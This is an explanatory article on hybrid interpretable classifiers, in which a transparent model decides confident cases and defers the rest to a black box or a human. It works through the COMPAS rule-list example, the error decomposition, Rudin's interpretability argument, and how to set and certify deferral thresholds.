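# Hybrid systems in which a transparent model decides confident cases and defers the rest

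## How a transparent model and a fallback share the cases

A hybrid interpretable model is a classifier that divides cases between a transparent model and a fallback. The transparent model, whose whole decision logic a person can read and follow, decides the cases it handles well. A deferral rule tests each incoming case and passes the others to the fallback, which is either a person or a black box. A black box is a model whose decisions nobody can follow by reading it, such as a neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees. Researchers propose hybrids for medicine, lending and criminal justice, where people want reasons for decisions but the most accurate available model often provides none. A hybrid gives up readable reasons on some cases to match, or nearly match, the black box's accuracy across all of them.

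The system's coverage is the share of cases that the transparent model decides, which papers on hybrid models mostly call "transparency". The remaining share is the deferral rate. A hybrid's value depends on how far coverage can rise before accuracy suffers, and on whether the deferral rule still sends the right cases to the fallback on new data.

### One case from start to finish

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, give a hybrid small enough to run by hand. They trained it on the COMPAS data, 6,150 records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. The task is to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. The transparent part is a rule list, an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a case settles it:

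1. No prior crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend.
2. More than five prior crimes and aged 24 to 30: will reoffend.
3. One to three prior crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend.
4. Anyone else: use the prediction of a random forest.

A random forest consists of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. It decides a case by combining the outputs of all its trees.

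A man of 41 with two prior crimes has a record, so rule 1 does not fit, and he is too old for rule 2. Rule 3 fits, so the system returns "will not reoffend" without running the forest. A man of 22 with two prior crimes matches none of the three rules, so his record goes to the forest, which returns a prediction without a readable reason. The record of a woman of 45 with ten prior crimes also goes to the forest because the list has no rule for her, though a probation officer might think her case is easy.

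On test data the three rules decided 42.7% of the cases, and the system as a whole was right on 68.1%. Ferry and colleagues hold back a fifth of each dataset for testing, about 1,230 records here, so roughly 525 people got their result from the rules and about 705 from the forest. The hybrid also did better on test data than the forest did alone. Ferry and colleagues chose this favourable case to illustrate the effect; on their two census datasets the hybrids kept pace with the black box up to about 70% coverage, without a comparable gain. Even in the favourable case, the system was wrong about nearly a third of the people in the test set.

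Ferry and colleagues define a hybrid as a simple model, a complex model and a region of the input space. The simple model decides every case inside the region (the covered region), and the complex model decides every case outside it (the deferred region). Coverage is the probability that a case from the population falls inside the region, which in practice one estimates by counting. It depends on the population as much as on the rules. All three COMPAS rules require an age of at least 24, and two of them require an age of at least 30, so the same list would cover a smaller share of a younger group of defendants. Coverage also can't be worked out from a system's predictions. Ferry and colleagues draw four toy hybrids that have identical outputs everywhere but four different regions.

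### How the errors add up

Because each case goes to exactly one side, the error of the whole system is a weighted average:

system error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × fallback error on the deferred cases

Selective risk is the transparent model's error rate on the cases it decides. A hybrid's overall error rate is its coverage times the selective risk, plus the share of cases it defers times the fallback's error rate on them. Ferry and colleagues use this identity in the proof of their generalisation bound, and it holds for any hybrid, whatever its parts. In the COMPAS example, 0.319 = 0.427 × selective risk + 0.573 × forest error on the deferred cases. Coverage and accuracy alone don't determine the two error rates. If the rules are wrong on 20% of their cases, the forest must be wrong on about 41% of its own; if the rules are wrong on 30%, the forest must be wrong on about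 33%. These two systems would be quite different for the people subject to them, even though their coverage and accuracy would be the same.

The last term is the fallback's error on the deferred cases. It is easy to use the fallback's average error by mistake, because people usually have that number from testing the fallback on all cases. The deferred cases are not a random sample, since they are the ones the transparent model could not handle, and many of them are hard for any model.

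Suppose a lender has 1,000 applications, 600 of them routine and 400 difficult. A black box gets 30 of the routine ones wrong (5%) and 120 of the difficult ones (30%), so its average error is 15%. A scorecard then takes over the routine applications and gets 36 wrong (6%), while the black box still decides the difficult ones. The system now makes 36 + 120 = 156 errors, or 15.6%, six more than the black box made alone. Someone who used the black box's 15% average for the difficult applications, instead of its 30% error rate on them, would calculate 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 9.6% and wrongly conclude that the scorecard had cut the lender's errors by more than a third.

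When the fallback is the same black box that would otherwise have decided everything, its errors on the deferred cases appear in both systems and cancel out, which leaves a simpler comparison:

change in error = coverage × (selective risk − black box's error on the covered cases)

In the lender's case that is 0.6 × (0.06 − 0.05), or 0.6 percentage points. The difference is zero when the transparent model does as well as the black box on the cases it decides. Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, looks for the part of the data where the black box is "overkill" because a few rules do as well. If the rules do better than the black box on that part, the hybrid is more accurate than the black box overall.

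Retraining the fallback for the deferred cases can change its errors there, so those errors may no longer cancel when the hybrid is compared with the original fallback. Ferry and colleagues trained a fallback this way for the COMPAS system. They fitted the rules first and then the forest, weighting errors on deferred cases about 2.7 times as heavily as errors on covered ones. A fallback trained this way has to be measured again on the deferred cases.

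The fallback's accuracy on the deferred cases also has to be measured on new data. Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, point out that a hybrid tends to defer where the black box looked much better than the simple model during training, and that in some of those regions the black box had merely overfitted, memorising accidents of the training sample. In their experiments, the black box's test error on the deferred cases could exceed ten times the simple model's test error on the cases it decided. Part of that gap arises because the deferred cases are harder and part comes from overfitting, and the ratio alone does not separate the two. Either way, a fallback's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the deferred cases.

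### What can stand on the transparent side

An ordinary rule list ends with a default answer for every case that no rule fits. In a hybrid, the fallback replaces that default, as the forest does in the COMPAS list.

A rule set is an unordered collection of rules, and a case belongs to the set if it satisfies at least one of them. Wang's hybrid rule sets use two such sets, one for each answer. In an example on heart-disease data, the model predicts disease for a patient under 35 whose maximum heart rate is at least 178, or for one who meets a three-part condition on cholesterol, a thallium test and the number of affected vessels. If neither rule applies, it predicts no disease for a patient over 40 whose chest pain is not of type 4. All other patients go to the black box. Some patients satisfy a rule from each set, and the model predicts disease for them because it checks the disease rules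 first. The complete reason for a "no disease" result from the rules therefore includes both the rule the patient satisfied and the fact that they satisfied no disease rule.

A decision tree sorts a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the earlier answers, until the case reaches a leaf, an endpoint that holds a prediction. Heile and colleagues define a defer tree as one in which a leaf may hold the instruction "defer" instead of a prediction. They also put such trees in sequence, so that each tree defers to another small tree and the last defers to the black box.

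A scorecard gives points for features of a case, adds them up and compares the total with a cut-off. The natural rule is to defer cases whose totals fall in a band around the cut-off, where the evidence on the two sides nearly balances.

Whether a model is transparent or a black box depends partly on its size. A person can read each tree in a random forest but cannot keep track of how all the votes combine. Heile and colleagues prove a form of this for majority votes. They construct forests of m trees, each of depth d, for which every equivalent rule list contains a rule with a number of conditions proportional to m × d. Each tree in their construction depends on its own d features, and a rule must fix the votes of at least half the trees to guarantee the majority. With 100 trees of depth 5, that comes to 250 conditions in a single rule, whereas no rule in a sequence of defer trees of depth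 5 needs more than five.

A hybrid's transparent part can also be too large to be fully transparent. Heile and colleagues mention a recent hybrid by other researchers that uses a single tree with between 100 and 1,000 leaves. A person could trace one case down such a tree but could hardly keep the whole tree in mind, so it is only partly transparent by the definition above.

### What can stand behind it

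A black-box fallback costs little to run, is always available, and always gives the same answer to the same input. Its builders can also compute its predictions for every training case, which is all Wang's method needs from the black box. Human reviewers take time, disagree with one another, and have often judged only some of the past cases. But they may know things that are not in the record, which is a large part of the reason for asking them. When people are the fallback, the deferral rate also determines their workload. At the COMPAS system's rate of 57.3%, an office with 1,000 cases a month would hand 573 of them to its staff.

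Wang compares his design to a hospital, where a nurse or resident handles textbook symptoms and one or more experienced doctors take the irregular cases. The analogy describes the division of labour well but is weaker on explanation, because an experienced doctor can be asked to explain a diagnosis and the black box in Wang's system cannot. Ferry and colleagues suggest letting a black box decide the deferred cases while a committee of experts regularly verifies its decisions. The committee has less to verify as the transparent model covers more cases.

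All of these systems route each case to either the transparent model or the fallback, which then decides it alone. Another family of models instead adds the outputs of a transparent part and an opaque one. For example, a scorecard might put the risk of default at 12%, and a neural network might then adjust it to 17%. A reader can see how large the correction was but not why the network made it. Because every prediction contains such a correction, no case has a fully readable reason, and the system's coverage is zero however small the corrections are.

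Routing also differs from explaining a black box after the fact. An explainer is a second model that approximates the black box, and Wang objects that it can be inaccurate and that two explainers can give different explanations of the same prediction. In a hybrid, the rule itself decides the cases it covers, so it accurately describes how they are decided.

### Why this answer, and why this deferral

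A person affected by a hybrid system's decision can ask why the case got its answer and why it went to the transparent model or the fallback. The system may provide a readable explanation for only one of these.

In the COMPAS example, a single rule explains both the prediction for the 41-year-old man and why his case was not deferred. There is no explanation for the 22-year-old man's prediction. The complete explanation for his deferral is that no rule matched, which anyone can check against the three rules in a few seconds. This means only that he falls outside the region that the training procedure selected for the rules to cover, not that his case is difficult or that the forest is good at cases like his.

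A defer tree gives a somewhat fuller reason for deferring a case than a scorecard with a band does. The path to a "defer" leaf lists the features shared by the cases that end there, such as being under 25 with at least one prior crime, while the scorecard shows only that the total was too close to the cut-off.

Other deferral rules are themselves models. A learned rejector is trained to output "keep" or "defer" for each case, and it can be a neural network. When it is, a readable model still decides the covered cases, but nobody can tell by reading the system which cases those will be. An applicant cannot know beforehand whether a readable rule or a black box will decide, and an auditor cannot write down the covered region. Ferry and colleagues hope that someone might one day certify a hybrid as working safely over the region its rules cover, because those rules are readable. With an opaque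 rejector, the auditor can only sample cases and see where they go.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest part of these systems is the option to give no answer. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, worked on machines that read printed characters blurred by poor printing or device noise. He assigned a weight to each possible outcome, including errors and rejections, and derived the system with the lowest expected cost. As an alternative, he sought the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate, and people still compare hybrids this way when they plot accuracy against coverage. VisionBib's character recognition bibliography lists the paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification. Later work mostly starts from Chow's second paper on the subject, published in 1970. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits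 that paper with the cost-based model, in which the classifier abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold.

Chow doesn't specify what handles the rejected characters. In the identity above, a penalty set in advance for each rejection takes the place of the fallback's error. Later work uses an actual decision-maker as the fallback, whose mistakes vary from case to case. Wang did this for interpretability with hybrid rule sets, first posted in 2018 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. The search for rules takes the black box's prediction on each training case as given, so it can favour rules that cover the cases the black box gets wrong.

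*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) is an early paper on learning to defer. This approach trains a classifier together with its deferral rule, taking into account where the fallback, usually a person, tends to be right. The classifier and the rule don't have to be transparent, and in most of this work they aren't.

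## Checking whether a transparent model alone is enough

A hybrid is worth building only if its fallback gets cases right that a transparent model would get wrong. The first step is therefore to fit the best transparent model and the best black box and compare their accuracy on cases neither has seen. If the two do equally well, a black-box fallback takes readable reasons away from some people without giving them better decisions.

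### One tree against XGBoost

A single split of the data into training and test records can favour either model by chance. The usual remedy is to repeat the comparison over several random splits, training both models on the same records each time. The difference between the two models' accuracies is calculated for each split, and the spread of these differences gives the error bar. This works better than comparing two averages because an unusually hard test set lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes most of that effect.

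Heile and colleagues compared a transparent model with a black box on 25 tabular datasets, with five splits each. The transparent model was a single decision tree of at most ten levels. Older algorithms such as CART (1984) grow a tree by choosing the question that best separates the outcomes at each step. The newer algorithm they used tries every available question, grows a quick tree beneath each, and keeps the question whose quick tree does best. The black box was XGBoost, which builds hundreds of trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. An automated search spent up to 12 hours per split tuning XGBoost, while the tree had only seven possible settings, so the tuning did not favour the tree.

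| Dataset | What the model predicts | Single tree, % correct | XGBoost, % correct | XGBoost's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aging | whether a person has seen at least two doctors | 80.28 ± 0.34 | 80.00 ± 0.28 | −0.28 |
| Shopping | whether an online session ends in a purchase | 90.10 ± 0.25 | 90.57 ± 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Churn | whether a customer will leave | 94.24 ± 0.36 | 95.74 ± 0.28 | 1.50 |
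| Phishing | whether a website is fraudulent | 95.28 ± 0.17 | 97.33 ± 0.15 | 2.05 |
| Wine | whether a wine's quality score is at least 7 | 83.40 ± 0.15 | 88.64 ± 0.22 | 5.24 |
| Rl | a yes-or-no label from a machine-learning contest | 76.14 ± 0.52 | 82.78 ± 0.34 | 6.64 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which measure how far an average over five splits would typically vary by chance. On Wine and Rl the lead is at least ten times its standard error, so the gap is real. On Shopping it is about 1.6 times, so the true lead could be anywhere from zero to about one point. On Aging the tree was slightly ahead, but XGBoost could still be better by about half a point. A comparison like this cannot prove that there is no gap, only that any gap is small, so people have to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter.

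Over all 25 datasets, XGBoost led by less than one point or not at all on 12, by one to two points on five, and by more than two points on eight. Differences on small datasets may be noise. On Coupon, which has only 108 records, the tree beat XGBoost by 5.5 points, but each model's accuracy typically varied by about 7 points from split to split. A tie can also mean that neither model learned anything, which is easy to check by comparing both models with a rule that always predicts the most common outcome.

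The size of the gap depends on which models the tree is compared with. Heile and colleagues also ran TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained for small tables, on five of the datasets. On Churn it reached 97.2%, which widens the tree's shortfall from 1.5 points to 3. On the other four it scored within about a point of XGBoost.

The tree's size also matters, because a tree with ten levels can have too many leaves for anyone to read. In one set of runs, Heile and colleagues penalised deferral so heavily that the system never deferred, which left a single tree. On Churn, trees with about 35 leaves were right on 94.7% of cases, and larger trees did worse because they overfitted. On Phishing, trees with about 29 leaves reached 94.2%, and trees needed about 140 leaves to reach 95.2%. Limiting the tree to one page therefore loses no accuracy on Churn but widens the gap on Phishing from two points to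 about three.

### Why noisy outcomes tend to close the gap

An outcome is noisy when people with identical records can have different results. Whether someone reoffends within two years depends partly on whether they find a job, and no model can determine that from a record made before release.

Noise in the outcomes shrinks the gap between two models' error rates. Suppose each outcome is reversed at random with probability ρ, where ρ is below one half. A model's error rate then changes from L to L + ρ(1 − 2L), and the gap between any two models shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ. If a black box is wrong on 5% of cases and a tree on 10%, reversing a random fifth of the outcomes raises their error rates to 23% and 26%, which cuts the black box's lead from five percentage points to three.

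Noise also makes complex models harder to train. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace this effect in four steps:

1. Noise raises the variance of a model's errors. A model that is wrong with probability L has an error variance of L(1 − L), so the black box in the example goes from 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.048 to 0.23 × 0.77 ≈ 0.177.
2. Higher variance makes training accuracy a worse guide to accuracy on new cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between true error and training error for every near-best model is at most (2/3n) log(R/δ) + √((2σ²/n) log(R/δ)). Here n is the number of training cases, R is the number of near-best models and σ² is the largest error variance among them. If σ² rises as in step 1, keeping the second term unchanged takes about 3.7 times as many training cases.
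3. Analysts notice the poor results on held-out data and switch to simpler models. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, the best depth for a CART tree fell.
4. Among simpler models, a larger share comes close to the best. Semenova and colleagues observed this on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

If many different models do almost equally well on a problem, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to read. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) contrasts such problems with image recognition, where a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language, but she argues that they have made little difference on noisy problems. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) uses a different contrasting case, in which a complicated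 function generates the label without noise.

The tests by Heile and colleagues mostly fit this account. XGBoost was right on only 63% to 71% of cases in the Abalone, COMPAS and Heloc datasets, and it beat the tree by less than one point on each. Tic-tac-toe has no noise, because the final board settles whether a player has won, and the tree reached 93.8% against XGBoost's 100%. A tree can also do well on a noiseless problem. On Monk2, where a short logical rule determines the answer, both models scored 100%. Rl does not fit, because XGBoost is wrong on 17% of its cases and still leads the tree by 6.6 points. A low limit on achievable accuracy therefore suggests that a transparent model may be enough, but the two models still have to be compared.

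### Rudin's argument and the reply

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of prior arrests. In her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and lending, she had not found a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box.

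One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, the commercial risk tool that the COMPAS data is named after, which takes more than 130 inputs. On the Broward County data, a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and prior offences had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. Another example is a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well, and one that she co-wrote won a prize. The Heloc dataset comes from that contest, and the later tree comparison is consistent with her report. The tree scored 70.5% and XGBoost 71.2%, with standard errors of about one point each.

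Rudin also objects to how people usually measure the trade-off between accuracy and transparency. Comparing a 1984 algorithm such as CART with a modern neural network shows little about what transparent models can do. Testing on a fixed dataset also leaves out their main benefit, because people can find mistakes in a readable model and then repair the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Reading the models and reprocessing the data improved the results more than changing the algorithm did.

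This evidence comes largely from Rudin's own projects, many of them on noisy records about people, and it cannot rule out exceptions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the bolder claim that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box. Rudin's 2025 statement is narrower and covers "most tabular data problems with noise in the outcomes". In a 2026 paper, Heile and colleagues, including Rudin, say that a gap remains outside the noisy settings.

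Ferry and colleagues answer that hybrids turn the trade-off into "something we measure and optimize". The curve of accuracy against coverage shows how much accuracy is lost on a given dataset as the transparent model decides more cases. This is compatible with Rudin's claim, since the curve may be flat. The method's weakness is that the curve describes only one kind of transparent model. If a rule list loses accuracy as coverage rises, a better tree or scorecard might not. A steep curve is therefore evidence for a hybrid only after someone has tried hard to find a good transparent model.

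### Other reasons to build a hybrid

One practical reason to use a hybrid instead of a black box for everything is that the cases the transparent model decides can need fewer inputs. Rudin points out that if clerks make an error in 1% of entries, more than half of all 130-item questionnaires will contain at least one error. If the errors are independent, the share is about 73%. A short rule list needs only a few entries for the cases it covers, but this saving disappears if the deferral rule uses all 130 inputs, as a neural-network rejector might.

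Deciding cases with the transparent model can also reduce computation. In the experiments of Heile and colleagues, XGBoost checked about 970 to 9,000 conditions per deferred case, depending on the dataset, while their transparent trees checked fewer than ten per case on average. This difference hardly matters for tables of data, because a computer makes several thousand comparisons in well under a millisecond. Avoiding the fallback matters more when it is a large neural network or a paid service. Human reviewers also have fewer decisions to check when the transparent model decides more cases.

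A hybrid can also outperform its black box, as the COMPAS system did on test data. Ferry and colleagues illustrate one reason with a board of 36 squares that a complex model can colour in 2³⁶ ways. If a simple model colours the middle 16 squares in four blocks of four, only 2²⁴ colourings remain, so the system has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. Their theory implies that some intermediate level of coverage gives the tightest guarantee. They warn that the guarantee is loose and assumes that a perfect hybrid exists, so a real system has to be tested to see whether it gains anything.

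### The hardest cases get the least explanation

The main objection to hybrids is that the people with the hardest cases get the least readable decisions, which are also the most likely to be wrong. Heile and colleagues tested single defer trees and found that the error rate on Wine was 4.7% for cases the tree decided and 19.5% for those it deferred. On COMPAS the rates were 31.6% and 36.2%, so a deferred defendant faces a higher risk of error and has no rule to dispute.

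How serious this is depends on what the hybrid replaces. If a black box used to decide everything, the deferred people lose nothing and the others gain a reason. If a transparent model could have decided everything, the deferred people give up their reasons in exchange for fewer errors. The size of that exchange is easy to work out. When a hybrid uses the same transparent model on the covered cases, every error it avoids must fall among the deferred ones:

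errors avoided per deferred case = gain in overall accuracy ÷ deferral rate

Suppose a hybrid defers 20% of cases and matches XGBoost's overall accuracy. For every 100 people it defers, it would avoid about 2 errors on Shopping (0.47 ÷ 0.2 = 2.35) and about 33 on Rl. Few people would withhold reasons from 100 applicants to correct two decisions, but correcting 33 might well justify it.

Some designs avoid the objection by deferring to a person, who can explain the decision, or to a second transparent model, as in some of the systems that Heile and colleagues tested. Either may be less accurate than the black box.

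### Choosing between the three

Rudin proposed a rule that organisations should not deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also offered a weaker version, under which anyone introducing a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The comparison above produces the evidence that both rules require, and a decision can follow from it in five steps:

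1. Before fitting anything, agree on the largest model that the people affected could read and on the smallest accuracy gap that would matter.
2. Fit several kinds of transparent model and several black boxes on the same splits, and tune all of them. If the error bar rules out a gap that matters, use the transparent model alone. It can still defer some cases to a person who knows things that are not in the record, because this adds no opaque part.
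3. If the error bar is too wide to tell, gather more data, and use the transparent model in the meantime if a decision can't wait.
4. If there is a gap, read the transparent model's mistakes, improve the features and compare again. If the gap persists, train a hybrid and divide its gain in accuracy by its deferral rate. Use the hybrid if it covers a worthwhile share of cases and avoids enough errors to justify withholding reasons from the people it defers.
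5. If the transparent part can cover only a few cases without losing much accuracy, use the black box and have people review its decisions. Where the law or the stakes require a reason for every decision, keep the transparent model and accept the lower accuracy.

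## Setting the confidence threshold for deferral

The simplest hybrid combines a trained transparent model with an existing fallback through a confidence threshold, with no new training. The transparent model decides a case if its confidence reaches the threshold; otherwise the fallback does. A good threshold depends on the downside of deferring a case, the fallback's accuracy on the cases it would receive, and whether the confidence values are reliable.

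### Where the confidence comes from

In a decision tree, confidence is usually the purity of the leaf, which is the share of its training cases that had the predicted outcome. If 180 of the 200 training applicants in a leaf repaid their loans, the tree predicts repayment with 90% confidence for every new applicant who lands there. A rule in a rule list has the same kind of confidence, computed from the training cases that match it but no earlier rule. All cases in a leaf share one value, so a tree with 30 leaves has at most 30 levels of confidence, and a small change in the threshold can send every case in a leaf to the fallback.

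For a scorecard or any other linear model, confidence is the distance between a case's total score and the cut-off. This distance ranks cases by confidence but is not a probability. To estimate a probability, a lender can calculate the share of past applicants with the same total who defaulted, or fit a smooth curve through those shares.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain: ambiguity, where the evidence is balanced, and novelty, where the case is unlike the training data. A confidence threshold mainly catches ambiguity. If a clerk types an extra zero into an applicant's income, the scorecard may score the application far above the cut-off and approve the loan with high confidence. Catching these cases requires a separate check, such as deferring any application with a value outside the range in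 the training data.

### Chow's rule

Suppose every deferral has the same cost c, measured in errors. A cost of 0.02 means that one wrong decision is as bad as 50 deferrals. Let r(x) be the probability that the transparent model is wrong on a case with features x. Keeping the case then costs r(x) on average, and deferring it costs c. The total cost is a sum over cases, and the choice for one case does not affect the cost of another, so the total is lowest when each case takes the cheaper option:

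defer if r(x) > c

This is Chow's rule. If the two costs are equal, either choice will do. With two possible outcomes, if the model gives "yes" a probability p, a "yes" prediction is wrong with probability 1 − p and a "no" prediction with probability p. The rule is then to predict "yes" if p is above 1 − c, predict "no" if p is below c, and defer in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, at which the model predicts "yes" for any probability above 0.8. The prediction is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, so an estimate of p only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

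The two kinds of error often have different costs. Suppose approving a loan that defaults costs 5, refusing a good applicant costs 1 and a deferral costs 0.2, and let p be the probability of default. Approval is cheaper than deferral when 5p < 0.2, so when p is below 0.04. Refusal is cheaper than deferral when 1 − p < 0.2, so when p is above 0.8. The lender should defer applicants between these two thresholds, which are not symmetric around one half.

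People often cannot put a number on how bad a deferral is. They may instead limit the selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize selective risk. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* proves that both versions lead to a threshold on r(x), as in Chow's rule, and differ only in where the threshold falls. The result also holds when the classifier is not the best possible one, as is usually the case with a small tree or scorecard.

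### When the fallback also makes mistakes

A real fallback's errors add to the cost of a deferral. If f(x) is the probability that the fallback is wrong on a case, deferring that case costs f(x) + c, and Chow's rule becomes:

defer if r(x) − f(x) > c

In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) state that the best possible deferral rule for a classifier that is already fixed depends on how much better the fallback is on each case. That comparison requires knowing the fallback's likely performance as well as the transparent model's own uncertainty.

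In this invented example, a transparent model has sorted 10,000 cases into four confidence bands, and each deferral counts as 0.02 of an error.

| Confidence | Cases | Transparent model's error | Fallback's error | Cost of keeping the band | Cost of deferring the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 4,000 | 2% | 2% | 80 | 80 + 80 = 160 |
| High | 2,500 | 6% | 5% | 150 | 125 + 50 = 175 |
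| Medium | 1,500 | 14% | 10% | 210 | 150 + 30 = 180 |
| Low | 2,000 | 32% | 20% | 640 | 400 + 40 = 440 |

Deferring is cheaper for the medium and low bands, so the best threshold lies between "high" and "medium". The next table compares all five possible thresholds.

| Bands deferred | Coverage | Selective risk | System error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 1,080 |
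| Low | 80% | 5.5% | 8.4% | 880 |
| Medium and low | 65% | 3.5% | 7.8% | 850 |
| All but very high | 40% | 2.0% | 7.55% | 875 |
| All | 0% | – | 7.55% | 955 |

At the best threshold, the transparent model makes 230 errors and the fallback makes 550. The 3,500 deferrals count as another 70 errors, for a total of 850. Someone who assumed that the fallback never made mistakes would apply Chow's rule with c = 0.02, defer the "high" band as well, and raise the total to 875.

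A rough estimate of the cost of a deferral is enough to set the threshold. The fallback's advantage is 1 percentage point in the "high" band, 4 in the "medium" band and 12 in the "low" band, so deferring the "medium" and "low" bands is best for any cost between 0.01 and 0.04 of an error. An office whose staff can take only 2,000 of the 10,000 cases should defer only the "low" band, which implies a deferral cost between 0.04 and 0.12 of an error.

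A single threshold is not enough when the fallback performs poorly on the cases where the transparent model is least confident. If the fallback's error in the "low" band were 31% instead of 20%, deferring that band would cost 620 + 40 = 660, against 640 for keeping it. The lowest-cost system would then defer the "medium" band and keep the "low" one, which no confidence threshold can do. Soen and colleagues note that simple rules based on the model's own scores can fail when the fallback is a specialist.

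With a tree, the decision to defer can be made leaf by leaf. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) takes a finished CART tree and turns a leaf into a "defer" leaf whenever the black box's errors there, plus a fixed penalty per case, are less than the leaf's own errors. With a limit on deferrals instead of a penalty, choosing the leaves becomes a knapsack problem, in which each leaf uses up part of the limit and saves some errors. On 15 real datasets, this conversion and two methods that plan for deferral while building the tree differed in error by no more than 0.60 percentage points on average. The gaps reached 10.9 points on some small datasets but did not consistently favour any of the three. In theory, the conversion loses little as long as the black box is about equally accurate everywhere.

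### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows the selective risk at every level of coverage. Drawing one involves sorting labelled cases from most to least confident, then going down the list and recording the error rate among the cases passed so far. In the invented example, the selective risk is 2.0% at 40% coverage, 3.5% at 65%, 5.5% at 80% and 10.8% at 100%.

Plotting system error also helps for a hybrid, because selective risk leaves out the fallback's errors. System error stays at 7.55% until coverage reaches 40%, so the transparent model can take over the "very high" band without increasing it. Raising coverage from 40% to 65% adds 0.25 points, and raising it from 40% to 100% adds 3.25 points.

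The curve depends only on how the confidence scores order the cases, so doubling every score, or squaring scores that are all positive, leaves it unchanged. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, stress that a confidence score need only rank cases correctly and does not have to be a probability.

Selective risk is an average, and cases just inside the threshold have a higher error rate than that average. At 65% coverage the selective risk is 3.5%, but 2,500 of the 6,500 people the transparent model decides on face an error rate of 6%. If the goal were the highest coverage with a selective risk of at most 5%, the transparent model would also decide about 1,055 of the 1,500 "medium" cases, each with a 14% chance of error, because the easy cases bring the average down. For the same reason, the threshold on r(x) in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option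 Classifiers* is never lower than the limit on selective risk and is usually higher.

If 1,500 cases have the same confidence, the transparent model can keep exactly 1,055 of them only by choosing at random. The theory allows for this with an acceptance probability for cases exactly at the threshold. Few organisations would want to tell two applicants with identical scores that a random draw gave one of them a readable rule and the other a black box, so in practice coverage has to stop at the edge of a band or leaf.

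### Certifying a threshold on held-out data

A measured selective risk is an estimate that varies from sample to sample. An organisation that promises an error rate of at most 5% among the cases its transparent model decides therefore needs a margin for sampling error. The usual target is a procedure that, for at least 95% of possible samples, selects a threshold whose true selective risk is within the limit. The test sample must play no part in training the model.

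For a single threshold, take the n held-out cases above it and count the errors, k. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the true error rate:

k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance of the bound being wrong, 0.05 in this example. The inequality holds for any losses between 0 and 1, and it allows for the largest possible variance, 0.25. The variance is much smaller when errors are rare, about 0.034 at an error rate of 3.5%, so Hoeffding's bound is wider than it needs to be. The exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, bound uses the fact that each decision is either right or wrong. It is the error rate at which a sample of n cases would contain k errors or fewer with probability exactly δ.

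Trying several thresholds and keeping the best one raises the chance of a false pass. If each test has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one in three tests can be up to 15%. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, here 0.05 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.0167 for each test. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which concerns when to accept a language model's answers to mathematical problems, combines the exact bound with this correction and requires the list of thresholds to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels.

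Suppose the error rates in the four bands above also hold for 10,000 new held-out cases, the limit on selective risk is 5%, and the organisation tries three thresholds.

| Coverage | Errors / cases kept | Measured risk | Hoeffding bound | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80 / 4,000 | 2.0% | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| 65% | 230 / 6,500 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| 80% | 440 / 8,000 | 5.5% | 7.1% | 6.1% |

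With Hoeffding's bound, only the threshold with 40% coverage passes. With the exact bound, the threshold with 65% coverage also passes, and it is the cheapest in the example. Using Hoeffding's looser bound would send 2,500 more people to the fallback on the same evidence.

Geifman and El-Yaniv built this test into an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk. It sorts m held-out cases by confidence and runs a binary search for the threshold. At each step it computes the exact bound, then lowers the threshold if the bound is under the limit and raises it otherwise. The algorithm divides δ by the number of steps, which is about log₂ m. With 10,000 cases, dividing δ by 14 would raise the exact bound at 65% coverage only from 4.1% to 4.2%. In their 2017 test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network was wrong on about 6.5% of images. With a limit of 1% and δ =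 0.001, the algorithm kept 78.6% of the test images, and the network was wrong on 0.92% of those.

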